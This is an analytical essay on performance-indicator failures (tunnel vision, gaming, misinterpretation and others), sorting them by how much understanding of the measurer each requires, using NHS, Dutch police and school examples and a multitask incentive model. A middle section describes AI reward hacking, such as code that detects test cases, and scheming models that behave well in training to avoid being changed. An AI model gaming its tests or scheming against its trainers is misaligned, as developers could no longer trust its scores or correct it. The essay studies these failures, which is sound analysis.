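# Which performance-indicator failures need a strategic actor, and which arise from optimisation alone

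## Performance indicators and the eight ways Smith said they go wrong

A performance indicator is a published or reported number, such as a hospital waiting time or a school exam result, that people use to judge how well an organisation, a person or a system is doing. An indicator scheme regularly collects these numbers from many hospitals or schools and attaches consequences to them. The controller, often a ministry or a regulator, is the body that chooses the indicators, reads the results and acts on them. The measured party is whoever produces the results, such as a hospital, a teacher or a laboratory.

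Performance-indicator schemes can damage a service as well as improve it. In *On the unintended consequences of publishing performance data in the public sector* (1995), the economist Peter Smith described eight kinds of damage. He did not oppose publishing the figures, but he thought most schemes would fail unless their designers took these side effects seriously. Researchers who study hospitals and schools have used his list ever since.

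### The loop of measurement, analysis and action

*The NHS Performance Framework* (Goddard, Mannion and Smith, 1998) describes an indicator scheme in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) as a loop of measurement, analysis and action. The controller collects figures on certain aspects of an organisation, interprets them in the light of the organisation's objectives and the conditions it works under, and then acts to change the organisation, after which measurement starts again. The conditions matter because a hospital in a deprived area may have worse results for reasons it cannot control. *Performance Measurement in the New NHS* (Goddard and Smith, 2001) adds a step in which the controller checks how the action affected the health service and adjusts the indicators.

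The NHS Plan, a government reform programme of 2000, shows what the action stage can involve. Ministers proposed to give every NHS organisation a traffic-light colour. Organisations would be green if they met all the core national targets and ranked in the top quarter on a national set of indicators, yellow if they met all or most of the targets but fell outside the top quarter, and red if they failed. The proposed rewards included easier access to a special fund, lighter inspection and more freedom from central direction.

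Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Targets and Gaming in Health Care in England*, class target systems as a version of homeostatic control, like a thermostat's control of a room. Someone specifies the desired result in measurable form, a monitor compares the actual result with it, and feedback follows from the comparison. Unlike a room, however, hospital staff change what they do when a ministry starts measuring it. The scheme depends on this response, since publishing performance data has little purpose if nobody's behaviour changes, as Goddard and colleagues point out. But behaviour may also change in ways the controller did not intend.

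### Why British public services adopted indicators

For many years the NHS managed with much less of this. Smith calls the older arrangement "clan" control, a term he takes from the organisation theorist William Ouchi. The centre relied on staff who shared its aims, and made little use of formal checks. Clan control suits work whose results are hard to measure and whose methods nobody fully understands, and Smith thought much of the public sector's work was like this.

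From the 1980s British governments became more doubtful about the growth of the state and about leaving professionals to judge their own work. They turned to a style of administration that academics later named New Public Management, which stressed markets, managers and measurement. McGinnes and Muthu Elandy, in *Unintended Behavioural Consequences of Publishing Performance Data*, trace this use of measurement to statistical process control, a way of monitoring production with numbers that appealed to Western firms when they had to compete with Japan. It then spread from business to government, often as league tables that rank schools or hospitals by score. Bevan and Hood note that the approach won support in the West just as the Soviet Union's own system of targets was collapsing.

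The official hope was that indicators would make the service more efficient and fairer. Smith thought one could also argue that central government wanted above all to keep spending within its limits, and saw indicators as a way to do so. The role of indicators in the NHS grew. Under the internal market of the 1990s, competition was supposed to be the main way of raising standards, but hospitals also had to meet waiting-time standards in the Patient's Charter and show yearly gains on a measure called the efficiency index. A 1997 government White Paper then moved away from competition and gave the main role to quantitative information.

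Goddard and colleagues welcomed that change but complained that the official documents took little account of how people might react to the figures. They also saw a flaw in the evidence that such schemes worked. The previous government had declared the Patient's Charter a success because patients were waiting less time for admission to hospital, but waiting time was the Charter's own main indicator. Shorter waits could not show what had happened to other parts of the service.

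### The eight failures

Smith drew his list from several sources, including British public services and the centrally planned Soviet economy. In 1993 he had already studied how publishing perinatal mortality rates (deaths of babies around the time of birth) affected the managers of maternity units. Goddard and Smith later restated the definitions and illustrated each one with an example from the NHS. Several of these examples describe what a target could easily lead to, rather than harm that anyone has measured.

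Tunnel vision means concentrating on the areas the scheme covers and ignoring important areas it leaves out. Suppose a target rewards doctors for prescribing a high proportion of generic drugs, the cheaper unbranded versions. Managers and clinicians may work hard to raise that proportion and neglect other changes in prescribing that matter just as much to patients.

Suboptimisation means that staff pursue narrow local objectives at the expense of the organisation as a whole. A hospital with a target for shorter stays can meet it by sending patients home sooner. General practitioners (GPs) and social services then have to look after those still recovering, and the hospital's figures do not include that extra work.

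Myopia means that people concentrate on short-term results and neglect long-term ones, which may not appear in any indicator for years. For example, a GP who prescribes an expensive drug to help patients stop smoking overspends this year's budget. The better health and the savings come much later, and the savings may well go to somebody else's budget.

Measure fixation means pursuing success as the indicator defines it rather than as its designers intended. One NHS standard required accident and emergency departments to attend to patients within five minutes of arrival. Some hospitals met it by employing a "hello nurse", who made contact with each patient within that time but did little more, and patients still had to wait for treatment.

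Misrepresentation means that staff deliberately misreport what they did, through anything from creative accounting to fraud. Patients' complaints may go missing, for instance, or a hospital may inflate its count of the work it has done. Smith pointed out that creative reporting is possible whenever staff have some discretion over how to record an event, as they very often do in a hospital.

Misinterpretation is a mistake by whoever reads the figures. Many things affect any one figure, and the reader draws a wrong conclusion because it is hard to allow for them all. For example, an outpatient clinic may have a high rate of missed appointments because of the kind of patients who live nearby, and a controller who looks only at the rate will blame the clinic.

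Smith uses "gaming" narrowly to mean altering behaviour to obtain strategic advantage, though other writers use the word for almost any abuse of an indicator. It typically occurs when the controller sets targets from past results. For example, GPs who know that next year's prescribing target will depend on this year's figure may deliberately do badly this year to get a modest target. Their incentive comes from the ratchet effect, in which a good result in one year brings a harder target in the next.

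Ossification is paralysis caused by too rigid a measurement system. In gynaecology, the NHS used the share of operations done as day cases, without an overnight stay, as a sign of good performance. New techniques then let departments treat some of these patients in an outpatient clinic. A department that adopted them could record fewer day cases, so it had a reason to keep the older method.

In 2001 Goddard and Smith added a ninth failure, complacency, a lack of ambition that comes from doing adequately compared with others. Many NHS managers had told researchers that they could probably do better but were content in the middle of the range, where they attracted no attention.

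Goddard and Smith acknowledge that the categories may overlap and interact. They use the hello nurse to illustrate measure fixation, but the same nurses appear under tunnel vision in the 1998 paper, which drew on interviews in eight NHS trusts. Both labels fit to some extent, because the nurse's time went into something measured at the expense of something unmeasured, and the greeting met the letter of a standard without serving its purpose.

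### How Smith explained them

Smith also grouped the eight by cause. He attributed the first five, from tunnel vision to misrepresentation, to mismatched goals and the difficulty of measurement. Goals are mismatched when the scheme leads the measured party to pursue something other than what the controller wants, or when the indicators depart from the organisation's objectives. In one of his examples, managers of local benefits offices resisted new computer technology that the centre wanted to introduce, because retraining their staff would have threatened their targets for settling claims quickly. Measurement is difficult in schools, for example, because their work affects truancy and through it a range of social problems, all of which would be very hard to capture in an indicator.

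Smith attributed misinterpretation and gaming to the controller's inability to process performance data properly. Public services are so complex that even a controller with all the facts might misread them. Gaming arises, in Smith's account, because the controller often has no benchmark except past results. It cannot tell what a hospital could achieve, so it bases targets on what the hospital achieved last year, which gives the hospital a reason to hold back. Ossification, the last of the eight, reflects an inability to respond to new circumstances.

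Smith attributed these problems to a mistaken picture of how public services work. The typical indicator is a ratio of an output to an input, which would suit a factory that turns known materials into well-defined products. But many outputs of public services are hard even to identify. Several organisations may produce them jointly, and they can take years to appear.

Goddard and colleagues later sorted the failures by the stage of the loop at which they arise. They placed most of them under measurement, faulty inference under analysis, and gaming under action. Franco-Santos and Otley (2018), in *Reviewing and theorizing the unintended consequences of performance management systems*, conclude that a system does more harm the further its designers' assumptions are from reality, particularly assumptions about how far staff share the organisation's goals and how certain those goals are.

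These explanations all describe faults in a scheme or in the people who run it. They do not specify how capable the measured party must be for the failure to happen. Smith gives misinterpretation and gaming the same cause, a controller that cannot process its data, even though the outpatient clinic with the missed appointments has done nothing unusual and the GPs have held back for a year with next year's target in mind. That cause helps to explain both cases, but we learn little from it about what the clinic or the GPs had to know or want.

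A classification from research on schools comes closer. Ehren, Jones and Perryman, in *Side effects of school inspection; motivations and contexts for strategic responses*, adopt a scheme that Inge de Wolf and Frans Janssens proposed in 2007. It separates "intended strategic behaviour", which includes misrepresentation and gaming, from "unintended strategic behaviour", which includes tunnel vision, suboptimisation, myopia, measure fixation and ossification. It divides them by whether teachers and heads set out to improve their school's assessment, which is a question of motive rather than capability. A head teacher who narrows the curriculum without meaning to deceive anyone still knows what an inspector is.

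*Perversity in public service performance measurement* (Pidd, 2005) discusses why measurement systems can have dysfunctional consequences even when people act with the best of intentions. Franco-Santos and Otley cite the example of a failing British hospital trust, which was the subject of a public inquiry in 2013. The inquiry found that senior staff had relied too heavily on the trust's performance system and that this led to neglect of patients and high mortality, although many of the decisions involved were well meant.

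### An AI model as a measured party

When the measured parties are people or organisations, it is hard to tell how much understanding a failure requires, because some understanding is nearly always present. AI models make the question easier to study because they are measured too, and they differ widely in how much they represent about whoever is measuring them.

The kind of model behind a chatbot is a very large collection of numbers, often many billions, which together determine what text it produces in response to the text it receives. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. Gradient training sets them, by a procedure that goes roughly as follows. The model produces an output, and a grader gives the output a score. The grader may be a person who compares two answers, a program that runs tests on computer code, or a second model that follows written marking instructions. The training program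 then estimates, for each number in the model, whether a slightly higher or slightly lower value would raise the score, and moves the number a little in that direction. If *w* is one of the numbers and *S* is the average score, each round replaces *w* with

*w* + *η* × (∂*S*/∂*w*)

where ∂*S*/∂*w* is the rate at which the score changes as *w* changes, and *η* is a small constant that keeps the steps short. The full set of these rates is the gradient. The program repeats the cycle a great many times, and whatever tends to raise the score becomes more common in the model's behaviour.

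This is the same loop of measurement, analysis and action, with the developer as controller, but the action stage differs. A ministry acts on a hospital through money, praise or threats, and the staff then decide how to respond. Gradient training changes the model directly. Nothing in the model has to represent the fact that there is a score, or who awards it or why.

AI researchers use the term "reward hacking" when a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs and scores them on a fixed set of tests. The model may learn to write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers without doing the calculation. The term applies whether the model arrived at this trick through blind adjustment or represents the tests as tests and sets out to pass them.

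Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is a model, and of whether it is currently in training, under test or in ordinary use. Some of this knowledge can come from the model's training text, which includes a good deal of writing about AI models and how companies test them. The task itself can also contain clues about whether it is a test.

A scheming model behaves as its overseers want while they are watching, so that it can pursue other goals later or elsewhere. For example, it might give good answers during training because it has worked out that bad ones would lead the developer to change it. To do this, it needs situational awareness and a goal that extends beyond the present task, so that the developer's later decisions matter to it.

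What must the measured party be able to do before each failure on Smith's list can occur? It may only need to repeat what scores well, or it may need to understand who is measuring it, or also to care what the measurer does next. Do the answers predict which failures will appear in any AI model trained on a score, and which will appear only in models that understand their training and plan around it?

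## How to decide whether a failure needs a strategist

One way to find out whether a failure needs a strategist is to imagine that the measured party lacks some capacity, such as the knowledge that anyone is measuring it, and work out whether the failure could still happen. If it could, the failure does not require that capacity, even if the people who cause it in practice nearly always have it.

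Suboptimisation needs some process that favours high scores, but nobody in the organisations being measured has to understand the score. For example, hospitals can meet a target for short stays by sending patients home early, which leaves GPs and social services with extra work. Suppose that each hospital has a fixed habit of discharging patients early or late, and that nobody who works there has heard of the target. Each year the ministry expands some hospitals with short stays and closes some with long ones. After a few years, more patients pass through the early-discharge hospitals, the average stay has fallen, and GPs are looking after more people who are still recovering. If the ministry instead left the hospitals as they were, the mix of habits would stay the same and GPs would get no extra work.

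The result is different for the GPs who deliberately do badly on a prescribing indicator this year to get an easier target next year. If they stop caring about next year's target, they have no reason to hold back, because it only worsens this year's result.

In this removal test, one clear case of the failure without the capacity proves that the capacity is unnecessary. Proving that it is necessary is harder, because one would have to rule out every other way the failure could arise, including ways nobody has thought of yet. With people, the test is also mostly a thought experiment, since nobody can make a head teacher forget that inspectors exist. Researchers can sometimes actually run it on computer programs and AI models.

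### Four levels of capacity

At the lowest level there is no optimiser. The measured party works as it would if nobody measured it, and no outside process rewards or removes anyone based on the score. Any failure at this level must come from the figures or the people who read them.

The next level is optimisation alone, meaning any process that keeps what raises the score, whether or not anything in it understands the score or the controller. One example is the ministry closing hospitals with long stays. Another is trial and error, as when a clinic tries several ways of booking appointments and keeps the one after which its figures improved, without knowing why. Gradient training also belongs here as long as the AI model represents nothing about its grader.

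A measured party has awareness of the measurer if it represents who scores it and how, and acts on that. A nurse who knows that the ministry counts waiting times but treats patients exactly as before does not meet this definition. Awareness lets the measured party plan. A manager who understands that the waiting-time clock stops at the first contact with a patient can work out how to stop it early before anyone has tried it, whereas a process without awareness can find the trick only by trying it. AI researchers call a model a "reward-seeker" if its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

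At the highest level, the measured party has a stake in later decisions. It acts to change what the controller will do after the measurement, and may accept a worse score now to do so. The GPs with the prescribing target are at this level, as is a scheming AI model that behaves well in training to avoid being changed. A party at this level must also be aware of the measurer. "Strategist" covers both this level and the one below it, awareness of the measurer.

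The table places each of Smith's eight failures at the lowest level at which it can occur.

| Failure | Lowest level that suffices | Why that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | No optimiser | The reader of the figures makes the mistake |
| Ossification | No optimiser | The measure stays the same while the work changes |
| Tunnel vision | Optimisation alone | Only effort in the measured areas raises the score |
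| Suboptimisation | Optimisation alone | A unit's score leaves out the costs it passes to others |
| Myopia | Optimisation alone | The score arrives before the long-term results do |
| Measure fixation | Optimisation alone, in many cases | Meeting the letter of a standard scores as well as serving its purpose |
| Deliberate misrepresentation | Awareness of the measurer (provisional) | To deceive a reader on purpose, one must know that there is a reader |
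| Gaming by holding back | A stake in later decisions (provisional) | A low score now pays off only through what the controller does next |

Misinterpretation and gaming, which Smith traced to the same cause, are at opposite ends of the table.

The last two placements are provisional because blind selection has sometimes produced behaviour that looks like strategy. The placement of misrepresentation also depends partly on its definition, since nobody can deliberately mislead a reader they do not know about. Whether a false report can arise without anyone intending to deceive is a separate question.

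### Misinterpretation

Some misinterpretations arise from how people count. The north of Great Britain once appeared to have more fires than other European countries because it recorded them with a better statistical method. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) quotes this example from a 1991 article by Bouckaert and Balk.

In other cases the count is right but the reader mistakes the cause. Goddard and Smith point out that a hospital's patients may stay unusually long for an administrative reason. If doctors do their ward rounds late in the day, it is too late to arrange transport for patients who are ready to leave, and they stay another night. A reader may wrongly conclude that the doctors are slow or over-cautious. A hospital that takes sicker patients will also have a higher death rate, and Goddard and Smith call the failure to allow for this the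 classic case of misinterpretation. Smith thought outside conditions mattered especially in public services, because a firm can stop trading in a place where conditions are bad but a public hospital or school usually has to carry on.

The clear-up rate of the Dutch police shows how an indicator can fall while the work improves. The rate is the number of crimes solved divided by the number recorded. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe a 1999 study by Wiebrens and Essers, which found that the rate was falling even though the police were arresting more offenders and the courts were punishing more of them. Crime had become more violent, but the rate gives a serious crime no more weight than a minor one. The police were also arresting more people who had committed a crime together, such as vandals, so each arrest solved fewer crimes on average.

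Some invented numbers show how group offending can lower the clear-up rate. Suppose the police record 1,000 crimes in a year and arrest 300 people, each of whom committed one of the crimes alone. The clear-up rate is 30 per cent. The next year they again record 1,000 crimes but arrest 360 people. Half of them each committed one crime alone, so their arrests solve 180 crimes. The other half acted in groups of three, so their arrests solve only another 60. Arrests have risen by a fifth, but the rate has fallen to 24 per cent. Wiebrens and Essers concluded that the indicator, rather than the police, was performing badly and that the authorities should replace it.

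The Dutch national police, Politie, still publish the rate. They recorded 805,559 crimes in 2024 and solved 236,346 of them, or 29 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in 2021. The rate is lower for crimes that leave few leads, including those with no physical contact between offender and victim, so a shift towards such crimes would lower it even if the police worked just as well. Faults in the data can also affect it. Technical problems left the count of solved crimes incomplete from November 2024 to March 2025, so the police gave no rate for 2025. The incomplete count would have shown a decline that the police had not caused.

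Chance can mislead a controller even when the counting is accurate and every patient is equally ill. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, note that deaths after surgery are rare, at about 2 per cent, so that one extra death has a dramatic effect on a surgeon's figure for the year. To see how large the effect is, imagine 100 surgeons who are equally good. Each performs 100 operations a year, and every patient has a 2 per cent chance of dying. The probability that a surgeon has exactly *k* deaths in *n* operations, when each carries a risk *p*, is

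*P*(*k*) = [*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)] × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

With *n* = 100 and *p* = 0.02, about 13 of the 100 surgeons will have no deaths in the year, 27 will have one, 27 will have two and 18 will have three. About 14 will have four or more, at least double the true rate. The chance that at least one surgeon will have six or more deaths is roughly four in five. In a published league table, that surgeon would look at least three times as dangerous as the average, and the 13 with no deaths would look perfect.

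Suppose the ministry then warns the 14 surgeons with the worst figures. Each still has an 86 per cent chance of fewer than four deaths the next year. About 12 will therefore seem to have improved even if the warning changed nothing, and the ministry could easily conclude that warnings work.

More data would help, but only slowly. The typical size of the chance variation in a surgeon's recorded rate is

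√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which comes to 1.4 percentage points for 100 operations. To reduce it to 0.2 points, a surgeon would need 4,900 operations, or 49 years of work at this pace. Bevan and Hood add that risk adjustment, which corrects the figures for how ill the patients were, cannot solve the problem. In this example there is nothing for it to correct.

The surgeons in the example have not responded to the indicator, but real surgeons may. Bevan and Hood cite anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates makes some surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who often have the most to gain from surgery. Unlike the misreading, this further failure occurs only if surgeons respond to the indicator.

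### Ossification

Ossification also needs nothing from the measured party, though this is less obvious because some cases involve at least some optimisation. For example, a gynaecology department that avoids a newer outpatient technique to protect its day-case rate is responding to its score.

Now suppose that the staff ignore the score and keep doing day-case surgery out of habit, even though the newer technique has become the better treatment. The department's day-case rate is still excellent, so a controller that relies on it has no reason to ask whether the department should change, and patients keep getting the older operation. The indicator did not cause the staff's habit, but the scheme was meant to help the controller notice and correct such problems, and an outdated indicator prevents this.

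A department that adopted the new technique purely on medical grounds would look worse than one that did not. Here ossification leads to misinterpretation, as it did with the Dutch police, whose clear-up rate was a well-established international measure that no longer suited the crimes they dealt with. *Celdagen zeggen meer over doelmatigheid politie*, an article in the Dutch economics journal ESB, similarly criticises the rate for lumping shoplifters and rapists together. Prosecutors wanted to weight each solved crime by days of imprisonment instead.

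One could reasonably define ossification more strictly, as occurring only if the measurement itself stops staff from innovating. It would then move up one level, to optimisation alone. Van Thiel and Leeuw describe a route to ossification that involves still more understanding. Staff learn which parts of their work matter to the controller and anticipate its demands, until they direct all their efforts at satisfying the monitoring. This can happen, but the department that merely carries on as before ossifies without it.

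Ossification may also be hard to see from inside an organisation. Van Thiel and Leeuw report a 1997 survey by Fitz-Gibbon of 104 head teachers of British primary schools. In answers to open-ended questions, the head teachers commented on all of Smith's failures except ossification. It may have been rare in primary schools, but people are also less likely to report an absence of change.

### How indicators lose their ability to tell good from bad

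Indicators can also become less useful because the measured parties improve. Marshall Meyer, a professor of management, and Gupta wrote in 1994 that indicators tend to "run down" in this way. They identified four processes that cause it, which van Thiel and Leeuw summarise.

In positive learning, everyone gets better at the work until the indicator no longer distinguishes the bad performers. In perverse learning, organisations find out what the controller measures and use that knowledge to manipulate the result. In selection, better performers replace poor ones, so those who remain are much alike. In suppression, people ignore differences in performance.

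Only perverse learning, as van Thiel and Leeuw describe it, requires people to be aware of the measurer. Positive learning may involve such awareness, but people can also improve through practice without thinking about the indicator. Selection does not require anyone to change. Suppression can happen entirely among those who use the figures.

Batting averages in baseball have run down without manipulation. A batting average is the share of a player's official attempts that end in a hit. In *The Secrets That Lay Behind Improved Corporate Performance* (Business Standard, 1997), Meyer observes that the gap between the best and worst averages has shrunk a great deal since the 1870s, and that nobody hits .400 any more. He favours the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's explanation, which is that coaching improved and so did the selection of players through the minor leagues. Meyer found the same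 narrowing in other statistics, including those on hospital stays and nuclear plant safety.

Narrowing makes misinterpretation more likely. If chance is unrelated to ability, the variation in a set of recorded results is the sum of two parts:

recorded variance = variance in true performance + variance due to chance

The surgeons in the earlier example, who each perform 100 operations a year, might instead have different true death rates. If those rates typically vary by 1.4 percentage points, about as much as chance does, then half of the recorded variance reflects real differences. If training and selection reduce the true variation to 0.5 points, that share falls to about 11 per cent. The surgeons are then more alike and perhaps better, but a league table will still rank them, and the ranking will mostly reflect luck.

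Manipulation can narrow the results too. Meyer's examples include police investigators who get several confessions out of one suspect to keep up their clearance rates, and workers who hide some of their output or share it with slower colleagues so that everyone exactly meets the quota. Meyer (2003) makes the general claim in *The running down of performance measures* that improving the scores on a measure usually shrinks the differences between them, whether or not performance has also improved. Narrowing alone therefore cannot show whether a strategist was at work. Meyer (1997) says that managers usually do not try to find out, and instead look for a new measure that still varies.

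Caspar Wiebrens tested for strategic behaviour in the Dutch police. Critics suspected that forces with agreed performance targets would chase trivial cases to raise their numbers, which would lower the average seriousness of their cases. Excluding Rotterdam, the average fell by slightly more than 1 per cent in 2003, but annual changes of 2 to 2.5 per cent were normal. Wiebrens concluded that the data did not confirm the suspicion, although about a quarter of the regional forces might have behaved in this way. A national average is a weak test when only some forces are likely to be strategic.

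### Earlier attempts to separate intent from its absence

Van Thiel and Leeuw use the term "performance paradox" for a weak correlation between an indicator and actual performance, and they distinguish unintended paradoxes from deliberate ones. The Dutch clear-up rate is their example of an unintended paradox. Their deliberate example comes from the NHS, which had agreed that nobody should wait more than two years for an operation. Waiting times appeared to fall, but they were measured only from the first hospital consultation, and hospitals postponed those consultations, so patients waited just as long in total.

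They attribute unintended paradoxes mainly to how a scheme is set up. It may have too few indicators, or the policy may have vague and conflicting goals. Some goals, such as national safety, are hard to quantify. Heavy monitoring adds to the risk because staff learn from it which parts of their work the controller cares about.

They then claim that a deliberate paradox can occur only where the conditions for an unintended one are also present. Their example is a labour exchange, an office that helps unemployed people find work. Its purpose is to help those who most need it, such as people with little education, but the controller counts how many clients find jobs. The office will score best if it takes clients who would easily have found work anyway. An office that does this on purpose exploits the gap between the goal and the indicator, and an office that did it unintentionally would also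 score better because of that gap.

The claim is plausible for cases like this one, where the strategist needs a weakness in the indicator to exploit. It is harder to apply to fraud, because an office could send in invented numbers even if the indicator captured the controller's goal perfectly. Any scheme that depends on the office's own reports is also open to honest mistakes, which could count as meeting the conditions for an unintended paradox. But almost every scheme would then meet those conditions, and the claim would rule out very little. A deliberate failure also needs both an opening in the scheme, which the claim addresses, and a measured party able to use it, which the removal test addresses.

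A classification by intent also has to specify whose intent it means. Van Thiel and Leeuw's discussion of "unintended" paradoxes includes American teachers who helped pupils to cheat in tests. The teachers knew what they were doing, but the people who introduced the policy did not intend it to have this effect.

Bevan and Hood, writing from the controller's perspective, argue that a target system works only if two assumptions hold. The first, which they call synecdoche, is that the part the controller measures can stand for the whole. They compare a few good measures to dials, which can be read directly, and a larger number of imperfect ones to tin openers, which can only prompt a closer look. Some other important work has no usable data. The second assumption is that gaming stays acceptably low. They use "gaming" more broadly than Smith does, to include hitting a target while missing its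 point and letting performance slip where no target applies.

Bevan and Hood say that when an organisation reports that it has met its targets, the controller cannot distinguish four possibilities. Everything may be fine. The organisation may have met the targets by neglecting work that nobody measures. It may have met them in a way that defeats their purpose. Or it may have missed them and manipulated the data to hide it. The last three correspond to tunnel vision, measure fixation and misrepresentation, which the table places at two different levels, so the controller cannot infer from a good result how much strategy lay behind it.

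Whether providers game, in Bevan and Hood's account, depends on motive as well as opportunity, and they describe four types of provider:

- "Saints" may not share all the controller's goals, but they have such a strong sense of public service that they report their own shortcomings. In 2000 St George's Healthcare NHS Trust drew attention to failures in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work itself.
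- "Honest triers" broadly share the controller's goals. They neither advertise their failures nor fiddle the data. In the 1990s the Bristol Royal Infirmary made no attempt to conceal evidence of very high death rates in its heart surgery for children.
- "Reactive gamers" also broadly share the goals but will game the system if they have reason and opportunity. When the government set a target for GPs to see patients within 48 hours, many patients found that they could not book an appointment further ahead than that.
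- "Rational maniacs" reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. The example is Harold Shipman, a GP who murdered at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998 and seemed able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

Bevan and Hood expect gaming only from the last two types. All four types know they are being measured, but they differ in what they want and what they are willing to do, so the scheme does not separate providers by capacity. It also allows for failures caused by honest people. A hospital full of honest triers may assign its staff to the work covered by targets and neglect other patients, without wishing to subvert the system. Bevan and Hood's wide definition of gaming seems to cover this result, although they say that honest triers do not game.

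Bevan and Hood also suggest that the mix of types can change under pressure. By analogy with Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good, saints and honest triers become reactive gamers when they learn that not gaming puts them at a disadvantage. This explanation depends on learning, but selection could have a similar effect. English health managers faced a greater risk of dismissal if their measured results were poor. If managers who gamed kept their jobs more often than those who did not, the share of gamers would rise even if no individual manager changed. Nobody would need to intend that rise, although the managers who gamed would still be acting strategically. Bevan and Hood could not estimate how many providers belonged to each type, because nobody had systematically audited the data.

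Pidd, in *Perversity in public service performance measurement*, blames the harm that well-meaning people do on the dominance of control over the other purposes of measurement, combined with an unthinking use of cybernetic metaphors (the thermostat is a familiar one). *Understanding perverse effects of public sector performance measurement* (2005), a companion working paper, adds that public services make the same mistakes repeatedly. If well-meaning people can cause these failures, bad intentions are not necessary for them. But a well-meaning manager still knows about the ministry, so we cannot infer from good intentions alone that a failure would still occur if the manager did not.

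### Strategists can cause the simpler failures too

Van Thiel and Leeuw list tunnel vision, suboptimisation and myopia among the tactics that organisations use on purpose to hide poor performance. If they are right, it seems wrong for the table to place these failures at the level of optimisation alone. An agency may stress the parts of its work that are easy to count and leave the rest out of its reports. It may also report only on its most efficient units, or only on its short-term goals.

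The table, however, gives only the minimum that each failure requires, so a failure that can arise without a strategist may still involve one. A manager may neglect unmeasured work as part of a plan, but a process that rewards measured work can produce the same neglect without anyone planning it. Van Thiel and Leeuw's example fits this reading. They describe some agencies' practice of skipping difficult clients as an unintended result of the indicators, and a page later as something an agency may do deliberately.

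The objection does limit what anyone can infer from the failure alone. If a hospital neglects its unmeasured patients, an investigator cannot tell from the neglect whether somebody planned it, and would need other evidence, such as a memo setting out the plan or neglect that stops whenever the hospital expects an inspection.

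## Tunnel vision, suboptimisation and myopia

One economic model covers tunnel vision, suboptimisation and myopia. If a hospital's score depends on only some of its results, moving effort towards those results raises the score. In tunnel vision, that effort comes from work that no indicator covers. In suboptimisation, other people's results suffer, and in myopia, later results suffer.

### The multitask model

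Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples was a dispute about paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. The standard economic model could not represent this dispute because it gave the worker only one task.

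In the multitask model, the worker decides how much effort to put into each task. Effort brings the employer a benefit *B* and costs the worker *C*. The employer sees only a measurement *x*, the effort on a measured task plus random error. The wage is *αx* + *β*, where *β* is a fixed sum and *α* is a commission on the measured result. A higher commission makes the worker try harder at that task, but it also makes the worker's pay depend more on random error, and the employer has to compensate the worker for that risk.

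Suppose that a teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1), which the tests measure, and higher-order thinking (task 2), which nothing measures. As long as the teacher does some of both, the best commission on basic skills is

*α*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *rσ*² × (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)]

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁, *C*₂₂ and *C*₁₂ describe how the teacher's cost of extra effort on a task rises with the effort already going into that task or the other. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the effort on thinking skills the teacher gives up for each extra unit of effort on basic skills. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra basic teaching minus the value of what it displaces. In the denominator, *r* is the teacher's dislike of risk and *σ*² is the size of the random error in the tests, so the commission should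 be lower when the tests are noisier.

If the tests are perfectly accurate, the denominator equals 1. Suppose an hour of either kind of teaching is worth 1. If an extra hour of basic skills displaces half an hour of thinking skills, the best commission is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it displaces a whole hour, the best commission is zero, even though basic skills are valuable and the tests measure them without error. If the two kinds of teaching support each other, *C*₁₂ is negative, and the employer should pay a higher commission than it would if basic skills were the only task.

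Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a stronger result about home builders. They assume that timely completion is easy to measure, while courtesy and attention to detail are not. They also assume that the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the builder ignores the unmeasured part, and that the builder finds an hour's work equally taxing whichever part it goes to. Any bonus for speed then draws all the builder's attention to speed, so the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk.

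The general conclusion is that an employer should weaken the incentive for one task when competing tasks are hard to measure. This helps explain why performance pay is less common than the older theory predicted. In fast-food chains, for example, a franchisee, who owns the long-term value of the restaurant, typically keeps at least 90 per cent of extra sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants usually get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. However, the builder result depends on people being willing to do a reasonable amount of unmeasured work for a fixed wage. If they would do none, removing the bonus would not restore the unmeasured work.

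The worker in this model knows the pay formula and plans around it, and is therefore aware of the measurer. The model shows that such a worker will neglect unmeasured tasks, but it does not show whether a worker without that awareness would also neglect them.

### Ten hours, with and without a planner

Suppose a clinic has ten hours of staff time a day. It spends *m* hours on work that an indicator measures and *u* hours on work that no indicator measures. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, so the indicator is √*m* and the true value of the day's work is √*m* + √*u*.

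| Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Indicator | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 2.65 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

An even split is best for patients. A manager who cares only about the indicator will put all ten hours into measured work, which raises the indicator by about 41 per cent and lowers the true value by about 29 per cent. Most of that loss comes from moving the last hour, which lowers the true value by 0.84 and adds only 0.16 to the indicator. Moving from five measured hours to seven lowers the true value by only 0.09.

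Without the manager, a coin toss each week moves half an hour of staff time either towards the measured work or away from it. The clinic keeps the change if the indicator rises and returns to the previous week's rota if it falls. Nobody knows what the indicator measures or who reads it. Because √*m* rises whenever *m* does, the clinic keeps every move towards measured work and reverses every move away from it. Starting from an even split, it needs ten moves towards measured work, which take about 20 weeks on average, and it then stays at ten hours of measured work and none of unmeasured work. If the clinic instead kept every change regardless of the indicator, the split would wander with no tendency to end there.

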